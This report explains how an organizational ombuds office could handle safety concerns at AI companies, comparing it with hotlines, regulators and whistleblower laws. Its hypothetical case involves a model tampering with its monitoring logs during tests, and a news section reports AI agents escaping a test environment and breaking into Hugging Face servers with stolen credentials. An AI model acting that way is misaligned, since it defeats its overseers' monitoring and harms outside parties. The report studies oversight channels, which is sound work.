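# The Organizational Ombudsperson as a Channel for Safety Concerns in AI Companies

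## What an organizational ombuds office is and how it handles a concern

An organizational ombuds office is a place inside a company, university, hospital or other organization where members can discuss a concern in confidence before deciding what to do about it. The ombudsperson, or "ombuds", listens, explains the organization's procedures, helps the visitor weigh the options and sometimes, with permission, carries a message or brings people together. The ombudsperson does not open investigations or issue rulings. Such offices spread through American institutions from the 1970s on, and Rowe and MacAllister (2025), in *The Unique—and Effective—Quartet of Standards of Practice of Organizational Ombuds*, put the current pace of new appointments at one or more a week. The idea of placing an ombuds office in an AI company gained support after the Right to Warn letter of June 2024, in which 13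 current and former employees of AI companies asked for freedom to raise risk-related concerns.

### Other offices with the same name

"Ombudsman" comes from a Swedish word for a representative. The best-known ombudsmen are public officials, called classical ombudsmen, who take citizens' complaints against government departments, investigate them and report findings. Their world association, which has more than 200 member programs in 100 countries, adopted its own ethics guide in May 2026, according to Ombuds Blog (2026), a news site for the profession. American states and cities borrowed the idea in the 1960s. Universities and companies then adapted it, usually setting up their offices under an internal charter rather than a statute, according to the report attached to the American Bar Association's *Resolution 503* (2026). A classical ombudsman may start out impartial but often reaches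 a conclusion and argues for it, whereas an organizational ombudsperson never reaches one.

In Germany and some other European countries, a company may also give the title of ombudsperson to an outside lawyer paid to receive whistleblower reports. The lawyer can keep the reporter's name from the company but passes on the substance so that the company can look into it. This is a formal reporting channel, and using it starts a process, whereas a talk with an organizational ombudsperson normally starts nothing unless the visitor wants it to. Rowe and MacAllister make the same distinction between organizational ombudspersons and corporate compliance officers who carry the title "ombudsman" and have a duty to receive reports for the company.

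An ombuds office's charter sets out its powers, limits and protections, which an employee can't learn from the office's title. Professional standards bind the ombudsperson, but only the charter shows what the employer has agreed to. At William & Mary, a public university in Virginia, the equivalent document is the *Ombuds Office Statement of Best Practices* (2009), which the office updated in 2025. It gives the ombudsperson access to the university's records and staff, rules out any role in formal proceedings, and gives everyone the office serves the right to consult it without reprisal.

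### The four standards

The profession's rules come from the International Ombuds Association (IOA), which overhauled them in 2022. They rest on independence, impartiality, informality and confidentiality.

An ombuds office's independence depends mostly on how the organization is structured. The ombudsperson reports to the highest authority possible, works outside the ordinary chain of command, chooses the office's staff, runs its budget, and holds no other post that compromises the role or could reasonably appear to. A head of compliance could not also serve as ombudsperson, because a head of compliance must act for the company on the matters that visitors raise with an ombudsperson in confidence. The 2009 standards explicitly ruled out reporting to a compliance function. The 2022 standards use broader wording because people interpreted "compliance function" in different ways, according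 to the International Ombuds Association's *Comparison Table for IOA Standards of Practice* (2022). Part-time arrangements exist, but the association's *Guidance for Dual Role Ombuds* urges organizations to appoint someone full-time with no other role.

The employer still pays the ombudsperson's salary. William & Mary's ombudsperson has open access to the president but answers to the provost on administrative matters, and the provost or a delegate evaluates the office every year. The International Ombuds Association's *DRAFT Compendium Document* (2026), a non-binding commentary on the standards, treats such arrangements as normally acceptable. It also encourages ombudspersons to keep records of them in case an employer retaliates, which suggests that the drafters considered the risk real. The American Bar Association's drafters went further and recommended that the ombudsperson have separate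 funds for a lawyer if the ombudsperson and the organization are on opposite sides of a lawsuit.

Impartiality means that the ombudsperson takes no side, has no personal stake in the outcome and steps back from a case where a conflict of interest exists or seems to. Until 2022 this principle was called "neutrality". The International Ombuds Association's *IOA Standards of Practice Ethical Principles FAQs* (2020) explains that an IOA task force canvassed practitioners and found that many thought the word confusing and too passive for someone whose job includes pressing for fair process. The change was one of emphasis, and the text still uses the adjective "neutral". An ombudsperson may tell a vice president that a procedure treats people unfairly, and need not be neutral about lawbreaking, but will not tell them that a particular visitor is right.

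Confidentiality covers the visitor's identity and everything the visitor says. The ombudsperson shares this information only with the visitor's permission, and may decline to share it even then. The only exceptions are an imminent risk of serious harm, the ombudsperson's own defence against a formal misconduct complaint, and disclosure that the law compels. No one but the ombudsperson can waive the protection, not even the visitor. The ombudsperson creates no permanent records that contain confidential information and destroys working notes on a regular schedule. At the University of California, Merced, the office shreds its notes once it considers a matter resolved and keeps only aggregate statistics (UC Merced, *Confidentiality*).

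Informality, the least understood of the four principles, means that an ombudsperson does not make business or policy decisions, judge disputes, conduct formal investigations or take part in disciplinary or grievance proceedings. Nobody can require an employee to visit the office. A complaint made there also does not count as notice, which legally means that a company has been told of a problem and may have to act.

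Rowe and MacAllister argue that each standard fails without the other three, and the way the role works supports them. An ombudsperson who made management decisions would have to keep records, and people would ask for them, so confidentiality depends on informality. One who reported to the compliance office could hardly stay out of formal cases, so informality depends on independence. An ombudsperson known to take sides would face constant pressure to act for one party, and one who leaked names would soon look like management's agent, even if the office were independent on paper. Rowe and MacAllister reason from the design of the role and do not compare offices that kept all four standards with offices that dropped one. Their argument does explain why the profession objects so strongly to employers who want, for example, a confidential ombudsperson who also investigates.

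The International Ombuds Association set out to clarify its standards of practice again in 2025. A task force worked from July to November, and its proposals went to members in January 2026 in *IOA Standards of Practice Revisions For Community January 2026* (2026), which sets them beside the existing wording. A final draft followed in June. Under this draft, according to Ombuds Blog's *IOA Seeks Feedback on Final Draft of Standards of Practice* (2026), an organization could no longer claim to follow the standards while leaving some of them out. The draft also lists disclosures required by law as an express exception to confidentiality and prohibits retaliation against people who use the office. Members had until July 16 to comment before the draft went to the association's Board. In late November, the recent posts on the association's blog included no adoption notice, so this report treats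 the 2022 standards as in force.

### An engineer with a worrying test result

A hypothetical case shows how the rules apply. An engineer at an AI company runs safety tests on a model the company plans to release in twelve days. In 14 of 200 runs, the model altered the log files her team uses to monitor it. The summary sent to the release committee mentioned "minor logging anomalies". Her team lead thinks the test was faulty, and she cannot show that he is wrong. As far as she knows, no one has broken the law. She also wants to keep her job.

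She telephones the ombuds office from home. This is prudent because William & Mary's office discourages e-mail, whose confidentiality it cannot guarantee, and the IOA's draft commentary acknowledges that an ombudsperson may not control phone logs or door-card records. The ombudsperson begins by explaining that the conversation is voluntary and off the record, that her name goes no further without her permission, with a few exceptions, and that telling the ombudsperson does not count as telling the company. Explaining these terms also has a legal purpose, since the American Bar Association's commentary treats a visitor who hears and accepts them as entering an implied contract. Under the standards, she agrees as part of that contract not to call the ombudsperson as a witness later.

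The ombudsperson then asks what she saw herself and what she heard from others, who else has the raw results, and whether she would be satisfied by a rerun of the test, a corrected summary, or only a delay. She may realise that the model's behaviour and the wording of the summary are two separate concerns, and that the wording is much easier to fix in twelve days. The ombudsperson can find out how results normally reach the committee and whether the company has a procedure for dissenting views. Going through the logs to determine whether she or the team lead is right would be an investigation, so the ombudsperson does not do that.

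The ombudsperson and the visitor then discuss the visitor's options. The IOA's draft commentary describes three, which can overlap: the visitor acts herself, the ombudsperson intervenes, or the visitor raises the concern formally elsewhere.

If she wants to act herself, the ombudsperson can help her prepare. *What Is an Organizational Ombuds* (2022), from MWI, a firm that supplies ombuds services under contract, lists coaching visitors on how to word a concern as one of an ombudsperson's tasks. She might ask the team lead to add the figure of 14 in 200 to the summary, along with his reasons for doubting the test, which he could do without admitting to anything. She might also write to the committee anonymously and in detail, which Rowe and MacAllister mention as an option, but if only five people have seen the runs, the letter will not stay anonymous for long.

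If she wants the ombudsperson to intervene, the gentlest option is a general question to the committee's chair about whether test summaries include the raw counts, without singling out a model or team. The ombudsperson could also describe her concern to the chair without giving her name, or sit in on a conversation between her and the team lead. If she wants to report formally, she can go to the compliance department, a hotline, a board committee or a regulator. The ombudsperson can tell her where to find each one and explain that, unlike the ombuds office, they make a record and can start an investigation. The ombudsperson does not act as her lawyer, so she would need to ask a lawyer whether the law would protect her if she reported formally.

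She decides what to do next, and she may do nothing. Suppose she speaks to the team lead without success and returns to the ombudsperson. She now lets the ombudsperson approach the chair, provided that neither her name nor her team is mentioned. Under the standards, the ombudsperson can do only what she has permitted and may still refuse, for instance if even a careful question would identify her. The ombudsperson tells the chair that people worry about detail getting lost between the test logs and the summaries, and the chair asks every team for full counts. The committee then sees the 14 runs. It may still accept the team lead's explanation, which may be correct, and release the model on schedule.

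Visitors have a little less control than descriptions of the office tend to suggest. Rowe and MacAllister write that, with very rare exceptions, only the visitor decides whether anyone else learns what they discussed. But the standards allow an ombudsperson to act without the visitor's permission if the action protects the visitor's identity, and to raise a concern with the appropriate people on their own initiative. Even if the engineer had chosen silence, the ombudsperson could still have asked the chair that general question about raw counts. The draft commentary notes a "tension between visitor autonomy and ombuds discretion" but leaves it for a larger review. This leeway is probably useful for safety concerns, though a frightened visitor might want to hear about it at the start.

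Her visit can also help reveal a pattern. Suppose that over the next two months, three people from other teams describe test results that became milder as they were reported up the company. The ombudsperson can then tell the chief executive, without identifying people, teams or models, that staff in several parts of the company believe test findings lose detail before a release decision. On MWI's list, such reports go to senior leaders annually and as needed. The ombudsperson may suggest options, such as collecting data on how teams write their summaries, but should leave drafting a new policy to managers. Rowe and MacAllister think an ombudsperson who wrote the policy would risk becoming its "owner" and losing the claim to impartiality.

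This kind of anonymity depends on visitors coming from a large enough group. An ombudsperson can report the concerns of four visitors as a pattern in a company of three thousand, but if all four work on a safety team of nine, their manager can probably guess who they are. The ombudsperson must then make the report less specific or wait for more visitors. If a release is twelve days away, waiting may mean the warning arrives too late to affect it.

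### What the office cannot do, and when it may break a confidence

This process does not establish whether the test result was real or whether anyone played it down. An ombudsperson cannot investigate, decide who is right, order a remedy or stop a release. Under William & Mary's rules, the ombudsperson also cannot impose sanctions or change policies. If the chair had listened and done nothing, the ombudsperson could have done little more than raise the matter with someone more senior, and only if the engineer permitted it.

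The ombudsperson also cannot protect her job. A charter may forbid retaliation against people who use the office, but the employer makes that promise and has to enforce it. The promise may not cover a manager who punishes her for confronting the team lead rather than for visiting the ombudsperson. The office's confidentiality also makes it harder for her to prove later that she raised the problem before the release, because the ombudsperson destroys the notes and will resist testifying. A careful ombudsperson will tell her early on that if she wants a record, she has to make one somewhere else.

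The imminent-harm exception lets an ombudsperson break confidentiality even when the visitor objects. Under the current standards, the ombudsperson may disclose what is necessary if "the failure to do so could result in imminent risk of serious harm". The ombudsperson alone judges whether this test is met, and the exception does not require them to disclose anything. The 2009 version also required that there be no other reasonable option. The current version has no such condition, but in practice an ombudsperson will usually look first for a way to pass on the information without exposing the visitor.

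Individual offices can define the exception more narrowly. William & Mary's covers a reasonable concern about possible violence or physical harm. The IOA's draft commentary is broader. It includes financial harm, patient safety and national security among the kinds of harm an ombudsperson might consider, and it advises each office to settle its own standard in advance. In the engineer's case, the release is close, but any harm depends on the test having been sound and on the model behaving the same way once customers have it. Under a rule about violence, the ombudsperson would almost certainly have to keep quiet. Under the IOA's wording, two conscientious ombudspersons could reach opposite answers in this case, which is why it matters to settle the standard in advance.

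## The case for an ombuds office at AI companies since the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) argued that AI companies hold a great deal of private information about the dangers of their systems and have only weak duties to share it. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, the signatories wrote, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. The letter did not ask for an ombudsperson. Eleven of the 13 signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and all four who still did signed anonymously.

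The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter said that broad confidentiality agreements prevented its signers from raising a concern with anyone except the company that might be ignoring it. Ordinary whistleblower protections did not help much, because they focus on illegal activity and many of the risks did not involve breaking the law.

The signatories therefore asked companies for four commitments:

1. A company would not use contracts to forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics through their vested financial benefits.
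2. It would provide a "verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former employees could take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organization with relevant expertise.
3. It would support a culture of open criticism, as long as employees protected trade secrets.
4. It would not retaliate against people who made risk-related confidential information public after other processes had failed.

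An ombuds office would not fulfil the commitment to an anonymous process. The word "verifiably" suggests that employees should not have to trust anyone to protect their names, but a visitor to an ombudsperson has to do so. The signatories also wanted concerns to reach three bodies that could act on them, and an ombudsperson normally passes on nothing without the visitor's permission. They doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could outweigh a company's financial reasons for avoiding oversight, and an ombuds office is arguably such a structure. The case for an ombuds office rests on a different problem, which a signatory described after the letter came out.

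### The step before a report

William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, wanted a system that didn't require people to trust a company to handle concerns by itself. His *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* defines a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it later. It also separates trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions. By these definitions, the engineer in the earlier example has a risk-related concern even though she can't prove that the model is dangerous, and her count of 14 runs is probably confidential but not a trade secret.

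Saunders said on the Big Technology Podcast that an employee may notice something odd but have no idea how serious it is. He wanted to be able to call a neutral expert for informal feedback before starting a high-stakes process. The expert might tell him that the risk looked small, and he could go back to work less worried. Saunders did not think government regulators could fill this role, and said that calling one could be "very intimidating".

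Kevin Frazier, a law professor, proposed a way to meet this wish in *Why We Need an AI Safety Hotline*, which MIT Technology Review published in September 2024. Frazier thought the letter's anonymous process would probably become formal and bureaucratic, with records, investigations and hearings, whereas Saunders seemed to want a "gut check". Frazier suggested a confidential, anonymous telephone line staffed by knowledgeable volunteers, such as doctoral students in AI and retired industry workers. Unlike a corporate hotline, it would let callers discuss a concern and learn the available ways of reporting it.

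Frazier pointed to ombudspersons as a model, but the federal examples in his article were mostly classical ombudsmen. The Department of Commerce set up the earliest in 1971 to help citizens in disputes with the department and to look into its actions. The Social Security Administration and the Internal Revenue Service followed. Frazier cited a review that credited such offices with improving relations between citizens and government and increasing voluntary compliance with regulations. Because that evidence concerns taxpayers and benefit claimants with grievances against an agency, we can infer little from it about whether an engineer will confide in someone on her own employer's payroll. Frazier acknowledged that an AI ombudsperson would have different tasks and staff from a federal one.

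The analogy also fails on what Saunders cared about most, which was getting an opinion on how serious a concern is. Frazier described ombudspersons as people who evaluate that, but an organizational ombudsperson helps a visitor think about seriousness without ruling on it. The engineer could learn from the ombuds office whom to approach, how to word her question and what might happen to her afterwards, which would help her decide what to do while she is unsure. She could still leave not knowing whether altered log files in 7% of test runs are a warning sign or a bug.

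Frazier left several details open, including how to keep calls confidential and how to recruit volunteers. He also thought the line might need a way to escalate the most urgent, verified reports to the authorities. To do that, somebody would have to collect and keep evidence to verify the reports, and callers would have to weigh each call almost as carefully as a formal report.

### Outside experts, auditors and evaluators

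The service closest to what Saunders described is Third Opinion, run from outside the companies by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people working at AI companies. An insider sends a question through an anonymous contact tool. AIWI helps the insider word it without confidential details, looks for suitable independent experts and passes on their views. The engineer could ask, without naming her company or the model, how often a faulty test setup makes a model appear to tamper with its logs.

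This gives her the technical judgement that an ombudsperson withholds. But experts who cannot see the logs can only answer conditionally, for example that a result is worrying if the setup was sound. They also cannot find out how her company's release committee receives its summaries, or speak privately with its chair. Third Opinion and an ombuds office would therefore complement each other, and an ombudsperson could reasonably tell visitors that the service exists. The ombudsperson would first need to know what the company's confidentiality rules allow, because a visitor who words a question carelessly could lose her job.

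Other writers have proposed giving employees an internal contact with more power than an ombudsperson. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024) that internal auditors could take on this role among others. Internal auditors check whether a company's risk controls work, and they report to the board of directors rather than to senior management. They could obtain the engineer's logs and compare them with the summary. But auditors document what they find, so she could not talk to them just to think aloud.

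*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, 2023) lists serving as a contact for whistleblowers among an ethics board's possible duties. The board's main advantage over an ombudsperson is that it could include people able to judge a technical claim. But a board that also advises on releases has a stake in the decision an engineer is questioning. Her name would also be harder to keep secret among several board members than with one ombudsperson.

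Proposals from 2026 concern embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside an AI company and examine its systems. Under tiered escalation, an evaluator who gets no adequate answer at one level takes the concern to the next. This suits people whose job is to reach findings. An employee could tell an evaluator about the 14 runs and expect a competent response, but the evaluator, unlike an ombudsperson, may have to include the matter in a report. The employee also needs to know exactly what she may tell an outsider, and uncertainty about this became important at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026.

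Each of these bodies is useful alongside the others. An auditor or evaluator is more useful to someone who already wants the facts established, while an ombudsperson better suits someone who has not decided whether to start any process. The ombudsperson's lack of power is part of what attracts such a person.

### Objections to an office inside an AI company

An ombudsperson with no background in machine learning may miss the importance of what a visitor describes. "The model altered its logs" and "the logging was buggy" can sound alike to a layperson. Although ombudspersons give no verdicts, they need some technical knowledge to understand which detail matters, even when asking a release committee a general question. An AI company could hire someone who knows the field, or train an experienced ombudsperson in how the company tests and releases models. It would still need independent experts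 for visitors who want to know whether their concerns are correct.

Concerns about the chief executive or the board are harder to handle. An ombudsperson normally has access to both, but the chief executive and the board also control the office's budget and future. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, wrote a memo about the company's security against espionage and shared it with the board after a serious incident. By Aschenbrenner's account, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #8*, the human resources department gave him an official warning for doing so. If the account is accurate, he was punished for taking his concern to the top of the company. An ombudsperson might have raised the security question with a director without naming him. That would have kept him anonymous only if few people knew he held these views, and he had already written them down.

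In its interviews, AIWI also found distrust of internal channels among employees of AI companies. People who agree to talk to a whistleblower organization may be more suspicious than their colleagues, so the interviews can't reliably show how common this distrust is, but they do show that a new ombuds office would have to overcome it. A company could make that easier by having someone other than the chief executive appoint the ombudsperson and by making the ombudsperson difficult to dismiss. If the whole leadership is the problem, the most useful thing an ombudsperson can do is explain how to raise concerns outside the company.

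The timing of AI risks creates another difficulty. The letter's signatories worried about harms up to human extinction through loss of control over AI systems. Such a danger may be several models away, and the imminent-harm exception was not designed for that. An ombudsperson could believe that a company was heading for disaster and have no clear permission to tell anyone who could prevent it.

Widening the confidentiality exception to cover any grave risk would probably backfire. A large share of safety concerns at an AI company might count as grave under some theory, so visitors could no longer predict which conversations would stay private. It seems better to keep the exception narrow and rely on what the ombudsperson can do without exposing anyone, such as asking leaders how they handle a certain type of test result. The drawback is that some serious warnings will stay in the ombuds office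 because the visitors who raised them wanted that.

As the engineer's case showed, the content of a concern can identify the person who raised it on a small safety team. This objection applies equally to the letter's anonymous process, because encryption can hide who sent a message but cannot make its contents less specific. An ombudsperson has some ways to reduce this risk, such as putting the same question to ten teams so that none stands out. But this approach takes longer to get to the problem, and the people who most need to hear the question may not recognise that it concerns them.

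The last objection is that a company could use the office to keep criticism internal. Executives might cite the office when employees ask for the right to speak to regulators, or ask why a critic who went public had not gone to the ombudsperson first. The letter's signatories accepted that employees should begin with an anonymous process once an adequate one exists, and claimed the freedom to go public until then. A company might therefore be tempted to present an ombuds office as that process. This would be wrong, because the signatories specified a route to regulators and to an independent expert body.

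The office is also legally convenient for the employer, because talking to an ombudsperson does not put the company on notice. Ten employees could describe the same danger to the office, and the company could still truthfully say that nobody had formally told it. Defenders of the office can answer that visits are voluntary and that a good ombudsperson explains external options as readily as internal ones. Both answers depend on the office's written charter, which would have to state that employees don't need to visit the office before reporting elsewhere and that choosing not to visit will never count against them.

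### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident. Around the end of September it fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, the technical contact for the outside investigators; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team.

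OpenAI says that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said that each had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also released an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI has not published the specific violations.

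The researchers reject this account. In a four-page letter that they published on October 8, they denied leaking to the press and denied any foul play in their dealings with METR, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. They also warned that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak. Each reported hearing a different reason:

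- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni said the company told him that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations, which implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied ever sharing any.
- Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She replied that OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and that the IT department had not removed it when she asked.

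These explanations are consistent with either a company looking for pretexts or one that investigated three people and found three different breaches. Outsiders cannot tell which is true without the evidence. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concludes that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

At the end of October, reports emerged that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). On October 29, twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asking him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information and to say whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising such concerns.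 They gave the company until November 13 to reply.

The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move quickly for the models to ship on time.

An ombuds office might have helped most before anyone was in trouble. Korbak had to talk to outsiders about a sensitive incident while following rules on sensitive information, and someone in that position needs to know what the rules allow. An ombudsperson could have asked the people responsible for the policy to clarify it in writing, without revealing who wanted to know. If Wang's account is right, hers was the kind of small administrative problem that an ombudsperson can often resolve by calling the right manager. But if,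 as OpenAI says, the researchers repeatedly broke rules they understood, an ombudsperson could at most have warned them of the likely consequences.

Once the investigation had begun, the ombudsperson could have pressed for fair procedure, including written reasons and a chance to answer them, but could not have decided whether the accusations were true, stopped the dismissals or reinstated anyone. An earlier conversation with the ombudsperson would not have authorised the researchers to share anything with METR or Redwood.

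The office might have mattered more to the colleagues who stayed. Frightened employees could have talked there without sending anything outside the company, and the ombudsperson could have told leadership how widespread the fear was. The two employees who warned about monitoring, however, had already spoken to people with the power to act, who reportedly chose speed. An ombudsperson could have helped them take the warning to the board, but the board could have made the same choice.

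The reported phone checks would also make it harder to run an ombuds office. Employees who believe that their company searched personal phones and objected to disappearing messages may doubt that it will respect an office that destroys its notes. Before opening one, an AI company would have to state in writing that its investigators will not look for contacts with the ombudsperson and that speaking to the ombudsperson off the record is not misconduct.

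## How an ombuds office compares with hotlines and legal protections

Suppose the engineer from the earlier example, who saw a model alter its monitoring logs in 14 of 200 test runs, goes to her company's hotline or a regulator instead of the ombuds office. A hotline is a formal channel that records each report and passes it on for possible investigation. Either way, there is now a written record of her concern. The law may then forbid her employer to punish her for raising it, but she can no longer change her mind about reporting it.

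### Reporting through a hotline

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) contains the most detailed public rules for a hotline at an AI company. Employees can call or write to the company's Integrity Line without giving their names. The Compliance team runs the line, tracks each report, consults specialists and can exchange messages with anonymous reporters. OpenAI says it cannot see metadata that would identify senders, though the content of a report could still identify them.

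Compliance could handle her two concerns, the model's behaviour and the wording of the summary, differently. If she alleges that someone deliberately misdescribed the results, Compliance may treat this as possible misconduct. It aims to acknowledge such a report within two business days, and she should hear back within 30 days. An investigator gathers documents and interviews people. If she reports only the model's behaviour, she has raised an "AI Safety Concern". Under the policy, the review of such a concern is not a formal investigation. Compliance checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can then close the matter or take it to senior leadership, an internal safety group or a committee of the board.

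That check suits her quite well, since part of her complaint is that the release committee never saw the counts. It might not establish whether the test was sound. With the release twelve days away, an answer within 30 days may also come too late.

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required large AI developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel. A company must update the reporter every month and give its officers and directors a summary of reports and responses every quarter (Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, 2025). An officer or director accused in a report does not receive that summary.

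AIWI, the nonprofit behind Third Opinion, criticised OpenAI's 2024 policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version at least partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations and called it the most comprehensive policy at any frontier AI company. But AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is from executives or whether an employee could enforce the promise of no retaliation. It found no appeal procedure and no written commitment to the monthly updates California requires, though OpenAI may provide them in practice.

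Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how Anthropic manages the risks of more capable models. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), anonymous reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. The officer can probably understand a technical report, but may have made the decision the employee is questioning. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also lists an emergency alert system and a general forum for safety suggestions. As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies, though xAI had reported having a private one in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of AI companies.

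Under OpenAI's policy, nobody has the job of hearing a concern off the record. Even a manager whom an engineer asks for advice is supposed to escalate problems promptly. The policy also counts using unapproved communication channels as possible misconduct, so an ombudsperson who takes calls on personal phones would need a written exemption.

Some employees hesitate even to find out how reporting works. AIWI's *AI Companies* describes one who found it uncomfortable to ask about the procedures and a former insider who believed that managers automatically learned who had attended training on them. An ombudsperson could explain the hotline to such people without anyone else knowing they had asked.

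### Evidence on whether hotlines work

In the best-known study of hotlines, from 2020, the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. According to AIWI's summary, companies with more reports had fewer government fines and significant lawsuits, and paid smaller amounts. This is encouraging for hotlines, because an executive might otherwise take a large number of reports as a sign of a badly run company.

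The study does not prove that the hotlines caused the difference. A company whose managers welcome bad news will probably receive more reports and also break fewer rules. Fines and lawsuits are also poor measures of success for problems like the engineer's, since a dangerous but lawful release might lead to neither until something went badly wrong. Nor can we infer from the finding whether an ombuds office would do better or worse than a hotline.

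The share of retaliation victims who reported internally doesn't show how risky internal reporting is. AIWI reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) involved people who had first reported internally. But most whistleblowers start inside the company, including about three-quarters of those who won SEC awards in 2021, so we would expect most victims of retaliation to have done so too. A company also can't easily punish someone it has never heard from. To estimate the risk, we would need to know how many people reported internally and were not punished, and the SEC's cases don't include them.

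### Going to a regulator

Most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in California, whose general whistleblower law protects employees who report legal violations to the government or within the company. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that this law does not protect someone who reports a serious danger that breaks no law. The signatories of the Right to Warn letter complained about this gap, and SB 53 closes part of it.

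Any employee may report a violation of SB 53. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, only "covered employees", whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that involves no violation. The engineer probably qualifies because she runs safety tests, but a colleague in sales who only heard about the runs probably doesn't.

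She must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. California's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also follow one of several listed pathways, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The pathway closest to her case is a model evading its developer's control. Her lawyer would still have the difficult task of showing that she reasonably saw a connection between 14 odd test runs and harm on that scale.

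She might do better to look for a violation. If her company's published safety framework promises that release decisions will consider full test results, a misleading summary might breach SB 53. She could then report the breach without having to predict a catastrophe.

Suppose she writes to the state attorney general, one of the recipients listed in California's *SB 53*. The attorney general's staff learn what she knows and keep a file. The company hears nothing until they contact it, and they may decide not to investigate. They may also lack the expertise to judge her evidence. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends that any agency receiving AI disclosures have access to technical specialists and work to fixed deadlines. Even the European Union's rules, which the paper cites as an example, allow three months for a substantive reply.

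The engineer would also have to be careful about what she sends. A federal law gives people immunity for revealing trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity may not cover a report about a danger that breaks no law.

Employees elsewhere face different tests:

- **Illinois and New York.** Illinois protects an employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. The test has no casualty threshold and no list of pathways. New York's law also covers dangers to public health and safety, and Ganz and Koch prefer its wording to California's. Both laws could cover a grave but lawful risk, so an engineer in Chicago may have less to prove than one in San Francisco.
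- **The European Union.** A 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of EU law. The EU's AI Act extends this to breaches of the Act, which became generally applicable on August 2, 2026. The directive does not cover a lawful risk as such, although a company that ignores a grave risk may be breaking the Act's safety rules. The EU also opened a secure reporting tool for AI whistleblowers in November 2025, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. In limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public, EU law even protects people who go to the press.
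- **US federal law.** Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. It would cover a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even a lawful one. The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, and in August Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, were still urging Congress to strengthen and pass such protections. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

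### What an off-the-record conversation costs

The table compares the three channels for an engineer in California.

| | Ombuds office | Company hotline | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the concern? | The ombudsperson; her name goes further only with her permission or under an exception | Compliance staff and the people they consult | The regulator's staff, and the company if they contact it |
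| What record exists? | No permanent record of what she said | A company case file | A government file |
| Does the company have notice? | Normally no | Yes | Not until someone informs it |
| Must an investigation follow? | No, and the office cannot conduct one | Depends on the law and company policy; OpenAI reviews safety concerns without a formal investigation | No, the regulator decides |
| Is retaliation forbidden? | By the charter, if it includes such a promise | By company policy, and by law if the report qualifies | By law, if the report qualifies |

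The ombuds office offers the most privacy and the least legal protection, and the two are connected. The law forbids retaliation for a "protected disclosure", which must go to someone the statute lists. Inside the company, SB 53 lists people with authority over the employee and covered employees with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. An ombudsperson who follows the profession's standards has no such authority. So the rules that keep the conversation informal probably also prevent it from counting as a protected disclosure.

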